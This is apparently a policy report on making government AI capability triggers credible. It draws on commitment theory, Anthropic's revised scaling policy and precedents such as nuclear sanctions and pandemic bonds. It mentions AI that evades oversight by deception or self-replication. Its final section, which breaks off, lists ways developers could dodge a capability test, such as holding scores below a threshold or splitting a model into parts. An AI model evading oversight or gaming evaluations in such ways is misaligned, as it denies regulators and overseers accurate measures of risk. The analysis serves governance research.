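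An ally could check the finding without seeing American secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, could build ten sealed systems to the same public description and run its own test of the model. A judge who doubted a certificate could also order a repeat test of this kind. If the first result was close to the threshold, chance could put the second on the other side, so the law would have to specify which result counts or require testers to combine them.

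## What makes a government's promise believable

A government's promise to act at a published capability threshold has little effect if developers expect the government to back down. They may have good reason to expect this even if the legislators meant their promise, because the officials who have to keep it will face a different choice.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

The problem is the time inconsistency mentioned earlier. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out later, even if the government's aims never change. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better not to build houses. A government might try to discourage building by announcing that it will never put up dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is the better choice. Builders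 foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the dams.

A frontier model can resemble those houses. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model with dangerous hacking ability would bring a country $12 billion in benefits over 90 days. Good safeguards would cost the developer $2 billion. Releasing the model without them would cause $7 billion in expected harm, mostly to other people. The government promises to bar the model for 90 days if it lacks safeguards.

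| Government's policy | Net benefit, judged before the developer starts work | Net benefit, judged once a model without safeguards exists |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | $10 billion, because the developer adds safeguards and the government never has to bar the model | $0 |
| Back down | $5 billion | $5 billion |

The government does best to commit itself before work on the model starts. Once a model exists without safeguards, keeping the promise means giving up $12 billion in benefits to avoid $7 billion in harm, so backing down looks better to the government. A developer who can work this out will skip the safeguards, and the country will get $5 billion in net benefits instead of $10 billion.

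A promise can work even if the developer isn't certain that the government will act. Suppose the developer would earn $4 billion from 90 days of sales, and safeguards would cost $2 billion of that. Without safeguards, it would earn the full $4 billion if the government backed down and nothing if the government kept its word. The developer should therefore add the safeguards if it thinks the government is more than 50% likely to act. In general, that probability has to exceed the cost of the safeguards divided by the sales at stake.

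Governments become more tempted to back down as hospitals, banks and ministries build a model into their work, which is another reason to test models before release. The American government took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, but only three days after launch, when few customers could have come to depend on it.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling argued that negotiators can gain by giving up some freedom. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. Negotiators can do something similar by staking their reputation, signing a contract with a penalty or sending an agent who has no power to change the instructions. In another example, which is close to a capability trigger, a law fixes the executive's position and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change it, so foreign negotiators can see that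 the executive can't give way.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer if they back down, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. They can also sink costs, which means spending money at the start that they can't recover whatever happens later, for instance by mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

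In the example, the government gains $5 billion by backing down, so tying its hands works if breaking the promise would cost it more than that. Sunk costs don't reduce the gain, so a government that has already spent $1 billion on testers still gains $5 billion by ignoring them. The spending is only evidence that the government takes the danger seriously.

Preparation helps more when it lowers the cost of the action itself. Suppose vetted customers could keep using the model safely while it was barred for everyone else, and they accounted for half of its benefits. Keeping the promise would then be worth $6 billion and backing down $5 billion, so the government would act even without a penalty for backing down. A narrow action is therefore more believable than a broad one.

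Evidence on whether leaders lose public support for making empty threats is mixed. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, gave Americans different versions of a story in which one country invades another. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing than when the president stayed out from the start. But Snyder and Borghard (2011) studied real crises in *The Cost of Empty Threats* and found that leaders rarely make threats they can't back out of, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. In another experiment, *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Levendusky and Horowitz found that a president who cites new information when backing down loses much less support.

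That last finding is discouraging for capability triggers, because a government can nearly always find new information in the latest test results. All this research concerns military threats, which voters notice far more than a government's failure to use its power to hold back software. A minister's public promise to act on a test score probably does little on its own to bind the government.

### What the law can bind

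Legislators can make stronger commitments, but someone can undo each of them. The table describes American law, where most of the AI proposals with real emergency powers have appeared.

| Device | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Self-executing statute | A later Congress, usually with the president's signature; in practice also a president who doesn't enforce it | Usually months or years to repeal; a day to stop enforcing |
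| Contingent legislation | The same people, and the official who has to make the finding | At once, if the law sets no deadline for the finding |
| Authority delegated to an agency | The agency, a president who replaces its head, a court or Congress | Days for an order; usually months for a formal regulation |
| Money appropriated in advance | A later Congress, or a president who withholds it | The next spending bill; at once if the president withholds it, perhaps unlawfully |
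| Contract | The agency that signed it | Days or weeks, at a price |
| Treaty | The president, by giving notice; Congress can also override it in domestic law | Often three months to a year |
| Waiver attached to any of these | The official whom the law names | A day |

No legislature can stop a later one from repealing an ordinary statute, but repeal is hard in the United States because a president who supports the rule can veto it, and a minority of senators can usually block it. A president can more easily decline to enforce the statute. In 2024 Congress banned the distribution of TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The ban took effect on 19 January 2025. The next day President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended that instruction several times. Drafters can make it harder for a president to leave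 a rule unenforced by letting state governments or injured companies sue to enforce it.

Under contingent legislation, Congress decides what will happen and an official decides only whether the condition has occurred. American courts have accepted this for more than two centuries. In 1810 Congress provided that if either Britain or France stopped interfering with American shipping, trade restrictions would revive against the other unless it did the same within three months. President Madison proclaimed that France had stopped, and customs officers later seized the cargo of the Aurora, a ship from Liverpool. Its owner argued that Congress had handed the president the power to make law. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *The Brig Aurora* (1813), holding that Congress could revive a law conditionally.

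The Court went further in *Field v. Clark* (1892). It upheld a tariff law that let in sugar, coffee and some other goods duty-free, but required the president to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American products he considered unequal and unreasonable. The Court called the president "the mere agent of the law-making department". Counting break-ins leaves an official much less room for judgement than deciding whether duties are "unreasonable", so the cyber trigger should be easier to defend than the tariff was.

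These cases settle whether Congress may write such a rule, but they don't ensure that officials will find the facts honestly. France went on seizing American ships after Madison's proclamation. An official can also avoid acting by never making a finding. The cyber trigger's 14-day deadline helps, because American courts can order an agency to do what a statute clearly requires if someone has the right to sue.

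Congress can instead delegate the decision to an agency, as long as the statute gives the agency a guiding principle. Rogoff (1985) argued in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that a government tempted to let inflation rise should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Likewise, a testing director with a long fixed term and no duty to promote the AI industry would have less reason to spare a valuable model than a commerce secretary would. But this safeguard depends on the director's job security, and presidents can replace most agency heads at will.

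Advance funding can support actions that cost money, such as repairing software or hiring engineers, but it can't hold back a model. Congress can appropriate funds that don't expire and that become available when the director signs a certificate. A president may still refuse to spend them. In 2025 the Trump administration withheld about $4 billion in foreign aid that was about to expire, and the Supreme Court let it do so while a lawsuit continued.

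A contract can make the government liable for damages if it breaks a promise. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings institutions. A government could promise hospitals and power companies emergency repairs within days of a trigger, and owe them damages if it failed. But most federal contracts let the government cancel for its own convenience and pay only limited costs, so the drafters would have to leave that clause out. A contract can also require an AI company to suspend a dangerous model, but it binds only companies that want the government's business.

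A treaty gives other governments a reason to object if one party backs down, and it gives them warning. A country can leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice. But U.S. presidents have ended treaties without a vote in Congress.

A waiver can undo the strictest of these devices in a day. Congress can also add a waiver later, as it did within six months of the sanctions that followed India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to overturn a president's waiver only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. Drafters who want waivers to be rare therefore have to restrict them from the start. They could require the president to sign each waiver personally, publish the reasons and the test score, and renew it every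 30 days.

### The cost of binding too tightly

A promise that is expensive to break is better than one that is impossible to break. Suppose the model in the example turns out to be worth $25 billion instead of $12 billion, perhaps because doctors need it during a pandemic. Releasing it would then be worth $18 billion after subtracting the expected harm, and a government that couldn't break its promise would lose all of that.

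Now suppose the government can break the promise, but doing so would cost it $8 billion in lawsuits and lost trust. In the ordinary case it would gain only $5 billion by backing down, so it keeps its word. In the pandemic it would gain $18 billion, so it breaks the promise. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) similarly concludes that governments do best if they can overrule the central bank, but only with a penalty that keeps them from doing so routinely.

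If a government promises to bar one model for 90 days, requiring it to publish its reasons for any waiver may well be enough to make the promise believable. A promise to pause the whole industry would need a much stronger constraint, because the government would be under far more pressure to break it. That promise is also the most likely to be a mistake, given how many alarms would be false.

### The Seoul promise

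At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union made a joint promise about thresholds in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China took part in the summit's discussions but did not sign the statement.

The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without suitable safeguards. They named two dangerous abilities: giving meaningful help to people trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without permission.

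The British government presented this as a breakthrough, announcing in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The statement itself was more cautious, describing a plan "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It included no numbers or government actions, and no country would face a penalty if the proposals never came.

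*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, collected in autumn 2024 with the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The experts broadly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them. Most thought companies should disclose when a model crosses a threshold, but the experts disagreed about what else companies should do. The survey was published in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit.

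Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, urged governments to agree on interim thresholds there and refine them later. Its *AI risk thresholds* argued that regulators of radiation and food safety also rely on expert consensus where data are scarce. It suggested starting with a limit on training compute and with thresholds for abilities such as helping to make biological agents or, for a model, improving its own code.

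The governments adopted nothing like this at the Paris AI summit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accused the French hosts of turning the event into a showcase for their own AI companies, and the governments of ignoring the Seoul promises entirely. "Entirely" is a little unfair, since the British AI institute and the OECD did hold an expert discussion of thresholds at the summit. But their account of it, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, listed what to do when a model crosses a threshold as an open question.

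A year later, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interpreted US support as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance.

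The Seoul statement lacked every device described above, so the theory would predict its failure. Britain and the United States had also changed governments before the Paris summit, and nothing bound the new leaders to their predecessors' plan. Still, the failure is weak evidence about capability triggers, because the countries never promised to act. They may have failed because thresholds are hard to agree on, rather than because anyone was tempted to break a promise.

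### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's promise included an action. From 2023, the company presented its safety policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy always let the company loosen its commitments under some conditions. The first version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate.

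The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
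- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic thinks likely enough to prepare for. Its main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, it would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models, and developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

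This problem was known before the revision. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director noted that companies were asking what to do if dangerous models already existed elsewhere and stopping might increase the risk (Painter, 2025). He wanted firmer rules for that case, including what a company would have to tell the public and how it should press for government intervention.

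Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave further reasons for it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy's higher levels seemed to require protecting model weights from states, which he thought Anthropic could not do in time without pausing, possibly for years. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Declaring that a model had crossed such a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed it. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

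Karnofsky also doubts that any leading AI company would slow down much by itself because of such a policy. He says he never saw unilateral pauses as a core aim, and accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to one.

Critics objected to the loss of that constraint. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. He added that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. GovAI pointed out that a pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act, and that a report admitting high risk but justifying release would not get the same reaction. It also thought Anthropic could have offered replacements that were easy to adopt, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board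 vote before releasing very capable models.

GovAI's researchers were less troubled than some when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, because they had never expected the company to keep it. If other informed observers hadn't either, the promise had already lost much of its effect.

The policy did work where keeping it was affordable, as with Anthropic's filters for weapons questions. Painter saw companies hire more security and safety staff once they realized that this work could delay their next model. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a moderately believable promise is enough if the safeguards are cheap compared with the sales at stake. Security against state attackers would have been far too expensive to meet that condition.

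Anthropic could also change its promise easily. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which did not commit it to anything. By July it had issued four more versions. The changelog in the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains another change to the threshold for automated research. A model would not cross it if AI merely kept overall progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. Anthropic made this change as its models approached the threshold.

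### How far the company evidence applies to states

A government can remove Anthropic's main reason for retreating, at least at home, by holding every domestic developer to the same rule. It can also keep its promise with tools it already has, such as an order barring a release, whereas Anthropic had promised security that nobody yet knew how to build. To abandon a statute openly, a government has to persuade a legislature, which is much harder than getting a board's approval.

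In other respects a state's promise is weaker than a company's. An election can bring in leaders who opposed the rule from the start, while the people who ran Anthropic in 2026 were largely those who had made the original commitment. Governments also face foreign rivals they can't regulate, so an American president could use Anthropic's argument almost word for word to waive a national pause that China had not joined.

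The distorted incentives that Karnofsky describes apply most directly to governments. A testing director who knows that a third break-in will bar a valuable model for 90 days has a reason to look for faults in the test, and so does every official who wants the model on sale. The pressure would be greater if the result triggered a national pause. Anthropic responded by separating its risk reports from any automatic duty to pause. A legislature that wants to keep the automatic action would have to protect the tester from this pressure, for example by having a second institute repeat any test in which a model achieved two or three break-ins.

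## How automatic triggers have worked in other fields

Legislators and international bodies have written rules that set responses in advance in nuclear policy, public health and UN sanctions, and some of those rules later took effect. All of them put officials in the position a testing director or minister would be in under an AI capability trigger.

### Sanctions after a nuclear test

The closest precedent is the Glenn Amendment, an American law of 1977 that Congress rewrote in 1994. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, it applied when the president found that a country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 had received or detonated one. The president then had to impose sanctions "forthwith". The sanctions ended most aid, arms sales, government credit and bank loans to the country's government, and restricted some technology exports. The president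 could delay them once, for 30 days of a congressional session, but could not waive them without a new law.

India announced three nuclear tests on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. President Clinton signed the finding against India the same day. Pakistan announced tests on 28 and 30 May, and Clinton signed a second finding on 30 May. He did not use the delay. Both governments had announced their tests, so he did not need to weigh evidence of whether they had happened.

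Carrying out the sanctions took longer. Nobody had used the law before, and no agency had written regulations for it, so the administration did not announce a full plan until 18 June, 36 days after the first finding. It left the ban on bank loans to a future executive order, partly because the Indian state was so heavily involved in banking, and Clinton waived that ban before the end of the year. The statute had removed the need to deliberate or find legal authority, but nobody had prepared to carry out the sanctions.

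Congress soon began to weaken the law. Its drafters had exempted food aid and private loans for buying food, but had overlooked the government credit that helps foreign buyers pay for American crops. Pakistan, the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat, was about to hold a wheat auction. Hathaway (2000), in *Confrontation and Retreat*, recounts that the Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt this credit, and the exemption became law the day before the auction closed. Senator John Glenn, who had written the original amendment, kept a broader waiver out of that bill by threatening to block the bill. The Senate passed the waiver days later, while he was away training for a space shuttle flight.

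| Date | Days after the first finding | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 1998 | 62 | Congress exempts farm credit for about a year, and medicine permanently |
| 21 October 1998 | 161 | Congress lets the president waive most economic sanctions for a year |
| 1 December 1998 | 202 | Clinton uses the waiver |
| 25 October 1999 | 530 | Congress lets the president waive all the sanctions indefinitely |
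| 22 September 2001 | 1,228 | President George W. Bush waives what remains, after the attacks of 11 September |

The statute had no end condition, so members of Congress who wanted to reward good behaviour had to pass a new law to do so. The cyber trigger's 90-day limit avoids this problem.

The sanctions were also milder than they sounded. By Hathaway's figures, India lost $12 million in direct aid, $9 million in housing loan guarantees and up to $5 million in earlier funds, while about $92 million a year in food aid continued. The United States also persuaded other rich countries to postpone some World Bank loans.

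The threat of sanctions didn't stop India or Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, and neither gave them up afterwards. Pakistan tested 15 days after Clinton sanctioned India, so it could hardly have thought the threat was empty. But an earlier law had already cut off most of Pakistan's American aid, which left it with less to lose.

The waivers may have achieved a little more. The White House's *Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1998) presented the first relief as a response to "positive steps" by both countries, which had made commitments about further testing. Congress had weakened the penalty for the 1998 tests, but under the 1999 law a waiver would lapse if the country tested again.

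### A yearly certificate for Pakistan

The Pressler Amendment of 1985, which had already cut Pakistan's aid, made a cutoff the default. Most economic and military aid would stop unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. An AI rule under which the government acts unless tests rule out a dangerous ability would have the same structure.

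The weakness was that the president wanted the aid to continue, because Pakistan was helping the United States arm the Afghans fighting Soviet forces. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, Glenn and other senators had wanted a certificate that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House and its allies won narrower wording that covered only possession.

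That choice mattered because Pakistan would clearly have failed the stricter test, while whether it "possessed" a nuclear device was easier to dispute. American intelligence had plenty of evidence that Pakistan was developing one. In 1981 State Department analysts thought Pakistan could probably already build a workable device, although it did not yet have enough nuclear material for a test. The following year, American officials found Pakistani agents trying to buy metal hemispheres for bombs.

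In *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1986), Reagan certified both points in one sentence and gave no evidence. The following July, American customs officers arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy special steel suited to enriching uranium. In August an American envoy told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that his country had enriched uranium above 90%, although he had promised to stay below 5%. Pervez was convicted on 17 December 1987, and Reagan issued his next certificate the same day, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

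The Pervez case raised a second trigger, the Solarz Amendment, which required an aid cut-off if a government or its agents illegally tried to obtain American materials for a nuclear weapon. State Department lawyers discussed whether the president could wait for the criminal trial to finish. The amendment's author, Representative Stephen Solarz, thought the president had to act once the evidence made a violation more likely than not. In January 1988 Reagan accepted that the amendment applied and immediately waived the penalty. Representative Jim Leach had predicted this, arguing that the law's severity made a waiver "virtually inevitable", and had suggested a partial cut in aid instead.

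Reagan's officials also had a reason not to learn too much about Pakistan's nuclear programme. The Wilson Center documents show they worried that if Pakistan told them the truth, the president could no longer make the required certification. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic.

In October 1990, President George H. W. Bush did not make the certification required by the Pressler Amendment, and aid to Pakistan stopped. Better intelligence may have contributed, but the United States also needed Pakistan less after Soviet forces left Afghanistan in 1989. Congress exempted most economic aid in 1995, but the military restrictions lasted until they were waived in September 2001. Pakistan had ordered 28 F-16 fighters that the United States could no longer deliver, as Senator Larry Pressler complained in the Congressional Record (1995). The Clinton administration later agreed to compensate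 Pakistan with $325 million in cash and $140 million in goods.

The cut-off may have had some effect. The Nonpro Archive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023) summarizes a confidential British file on talks about resuming the certificates. Pakistan claimed that it had stopped making highly enriched uranium and turning it into metal, but it cited domestic politics in refusing to destroy the bomb cores it already had. An earlier cut-off might have come before those cores existed. But Perkovich's *Could Anything Be Done to Stop Them* finds no single decision in the public record that would have made Pakistan abandon its programme.

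### Vaccine contracts in 2009

Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, some governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that would take effect once a pandemic began. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009. Its definition required the virus to be spreading in communities in at least two WHO regions, however severe the disease was. The director-general made the decision with advice from a committee whose membership the WHO kept secret until the pandemic was over.

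When the WHO declared H1N1 a pandemic in 2009, action followed at once. *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1* describes a race among a few manufacturers, some of which had contracts that required them to switch production to pandemic vaccine. Other contracts gave governments an option to order. For example, Clinical Trials Arena reported that agreements with the company Baxter let health authorities place orders once the WHO had declared a pandemic.

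The contracts saved governments time negotiating, but manufacturers still needed months to choose a strain, grow the virus and test the vaccine. In the United States and Hong Kong the first doses arrived at the peak of the main wave, largely too late to protect people, according to the National Academies, an American scientific body. Most governments had no such contracts. In September 2009 several rich countries promised to share some of their vaccine, but the United States then postponed its donation because it was short of doses.

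The pandemic also turned out to be milder than many governments had feared. France cancelled 50 million of the 94 million vaccine doses it had ordered. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, criticized the secrecy of the WHO's decisions and the waste of public money. A review committee convened by the WHO reported in 2011 that it found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticized the secrecy about the advisers and the lack of a good measure of the disease's severity.

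The WHO applied its definition of a pandemic correctly, since the virus had spread around the world. But governments had tied expensive contracts to a condition based only on spread, and the pandemic was too mild to justify so much vaccine. A capability trigger could go wrong in the same way if its test counted how many systems a model could break into, but those systems were unimportant.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

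The World Bank (2020) set up its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed how hard it was to raise money quickly. Part of it worked like insurance. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of bonds, whose buyers would lose some of their money if an outbreak met a set of numerical conditions. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, did the calculations, so neither the bank nor the investors decided whether to pay.

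By late August 2019, an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had caused almost 1,700 confirmed deaths, far more than the bonds required for a payout, according to the trade publication Artemis. But the conditions also required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country, a World Bank official told Reuters journalist Strohecker. The outbreak had not spread enough across a border, so the bonds paid nothing. A separate cash fund within the facility, which did not depend on the bond conditions, provided $50 million.

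The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out for COVID-19, but slowly. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. According to Artemis, the last condition for payment, on the growth rate of cases, was met on 31 March. AIR Worldwide confirmed this on 16 April, and the bank divided the money among countries later that month. The countries had received all of it by 30 September.

The virus spread much faster than the procedure moved. The World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020) puts reported cases in the poorest countries at 4,653 when the conditions were met and 35,195 on 24 April, nearly three doublings in 24 days. The $195.84 million payout averaged about $3 million per country, while the bank had committed up to $160 billion to the pandemic from other sources.

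Requiring several conditions, such as two positive tests of an AI model, reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. The bond designers had a financial reason to accept that, because investors would presumably have demanded higher interest on bonds that paid out more easily. A legislature that had to win over a reluctant AI industry might be tempted to add conditions for a similar reason.

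The facility closed in April 2021. The World Bank's *Ebola Outbreak Response* (2026) reports that when Ebola broke out again in 2026, Congo coordinated its response from an emergency centre that the bank had paid to restore four years earlier. The building also held stockpiled supplies, and a laboratory the bank had helped establish was testing for the virus. These preparations are much closer than the facility to what Winter and Bullock recommend for AI, because a government can use them whether or not an outbreak meets a formula.

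### The Iran snapback

Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can normally veto sanctions. When the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, it added a "snapback" procedure that let a veto restore sanctions instead of blocking them. A country in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution even if Russia and China supported it.

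The condition was vague, and each participant could judge for itself whether Iran had met it. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, according to Covington's *Reimposition of UN Mandated Sanctions Against Iran* (2025). On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so no veto was needed. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to wait another six months. Six earlier resolutions came back into force on the evening of 27 September, according to a UN note quoted in AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025).

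The three European governments were due to lose the right to use the procedure for good in October, and that deadline probably encouraged them to act. They had offered to extend it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its stockpile of highly enriched uranium.

A rule designed to prevent vetoes can still fail if governments dispute who may use it. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to start the snapback in 2020, but thirteen Council members said its notice was invalid, and UN officials did not restore the sanctions. Opponents of the 2025 snapback cited that precedent. A letter in the records of the United Nations (2025) accuses UN officials of taking sides by announcing the sanctions despite the disagreement. A capability trigger could face a similar dispute if, for example, a president replaced the testing director and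 a developer challenged the new director's right to sign certificates.

The threat of sanctions may have influenced Iran more than the sanctions did. During the 30 days, Iran reached an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors. After the sanctions returned, Iran moved to suspend the agreement (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The 2026 war between the United States and Iran makes any later effect of the sanctions hard to isolate.

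Iran also had reason to doubt that cooperation would protect it, because the United States had restored its own sanctions on Iran in 2018 despite evidence that Iran was keeping to the deal. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that a threat of sanctions works only if a government believes it can avoid them by complying. AI developers would similarly have less reason to add safeguards if they expected officials to hold back their models anyway.

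### The cases compared

| Rule | Condition | Who judged | Did the action follow? | How long did it last? | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn Amendment | Nuclear test | US president | Yes, within two days | Two months intact, then over three years in weaker form | Neither country gave up its weapons; both made commitments on further tests |
| Pressler Amendment | No certificate that Pakistan lacked a nuclear device | US president | Only in 1990, after years of contrary intelligence | Five years for most economic aid, 11 for military aid | Pakistan claimed a partial freeze but kept its bomb cores |
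| 2009 vaccine contracts | Declared pandemic | WHO director-general | Yes, but most vaccine came late | 14 months, until the WHO declared the pandemic over | Manufacturers switched production |
| Pandemic bonds | Numbers of cases and deaths, spread and growth | Outside firm | Not for Ebola; late for COVID-19 | One payout | Not intended to change behaviour |
| Iran snapback | "Significant non-performance" | Any participant in the deal | In 2025, but not in 2020 | No set end date | Iran moved to suspend an inspection agreement |

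The Glenn and Pressler Amendments are the most useful comparison, because both required an American president to make a finding about nuclear weapons. Under the Glenn Amendment, a president signed the finding within two days of an announced explosion. Under the Pressler Amendment, presidents found reasons to continue aid to Pakistan for years while the evidence was secret intelligence that they could still dispute. Breaking into sealed computers is more like the explosion, while automated AI research is more like Pakistan's programme, in that the evidence is ambiguous and governments have strong reasons to ignore it.

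An independent judge would have made the Pressler certificates more believable, but the pandemic bonds had one and still failed to help during the Ebola outbreak. The judge, AIR Worldwide, could apply the formula honestly but could not correct it. A capability trigger therefore needs a way to update its test, preferably before anyone has to apply it to a particular model.

How long an action lasts depends largely on who can end it. The Glenn sanctions hurt American wheat farmers, who had representatives in Congress, and Congress could change the law. The Security Council can lift the restored sanctions on Iran only by passing a resolution that no permanent member vetoes. Under the cyber trigger, hospitals and banks that lost access to a model would be in the farmers' position. The exemption for vetted defenders should reduce the pressure to end the action, but a drafter would also have to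 look for less obvious groups of people the action would hurt. Congress failed to do this with farm credit when it wrote the Glenn Amendment.

Smaller actions might also have been more likely to take effect. Leach's partial cut in aid would have been easier for Reagan to impose than a complete one, and it would still have cost Pakistan something. This fits the earlier argument that governments are more likely to carry out a narrow action they have promised. But Reagan never tried a partial cut, so there is no way to know whether he would have waived that too.

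### Why these cases may mislead

These five cases are chosen examples that resemble a capability trigger in some way, and most became well known because something went wrong. Rules that work routinely, such as automatic trading halts when share prices fall sharply, attract less attention. The number of successes and failures among the five is therefore a poor guide to how often such rules work.

The effect of sanctions is hard to judge from the cases where they were imposed, because the threat succeeds when nobody has to carry it out. In a hypothetical case, 20 countries consider building nuclear weapons, and the threat of US sanctions deters 12. The other eight, which depend little on the United States, go ahead, and sanctions stop none of them. Anyone who studied only the imposed sanctions would count no successes in eight attempts, although the threat had prevented 12 weapons programmes.

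Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that the sanctions Congress began requiring in the late 1970s failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but deterred countries from starting new ones, especially countries that depended on the United States for trade or security. His evidence includes a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He would expect sanctions to fail against a country like India, which had first tested a nuclear device in 1974, three years before the Glenn Amendment.

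Miller's argument is a good reason not to dismiss automatic sanctions because of what happened in 1998. It is harder to tell how much they reduced new weapons programmes, since alliances and changes in the countries themselves also matter. The effect of capability triggers on AI would also be hard to measure, because the public record would contain all of the disputed orders but few of the cases in which developers added safeguards or delayed risky models to avoid a trigger.

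## How developers could game a trigger, and how rival states would respond

A legislature wants a trigger to make developers add safeguards or hold back risky models, but a developer might instead arrange its product, tests or paperwork so that the trigger never fires. Foreign governments, which the law does not bind, may react to a trigger by speeding up or hiding their own AI work.

### Ways to avoid a trigger

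The cyber trigger bars general release of a model that breaks into three of ten sealed systems. A developer with a model near that score could try to avoid the order in at least five ways:

- **Stopping just below the threshold.** The developer keeps the score at two while the model improves at attacks that the ten systems don't cover.
- **Weak testing.** If the law relies on evaluators whom the developer chooses and pays, they may stop early or leave out tools that customers will have.
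- **Splitting a system into parts.** One model finds flaws and another turns them into break-ins, so neither reaches three alone.
- **Delaying disclosure.** The developer calls a finished model unfinished and uses it inside the company for months.
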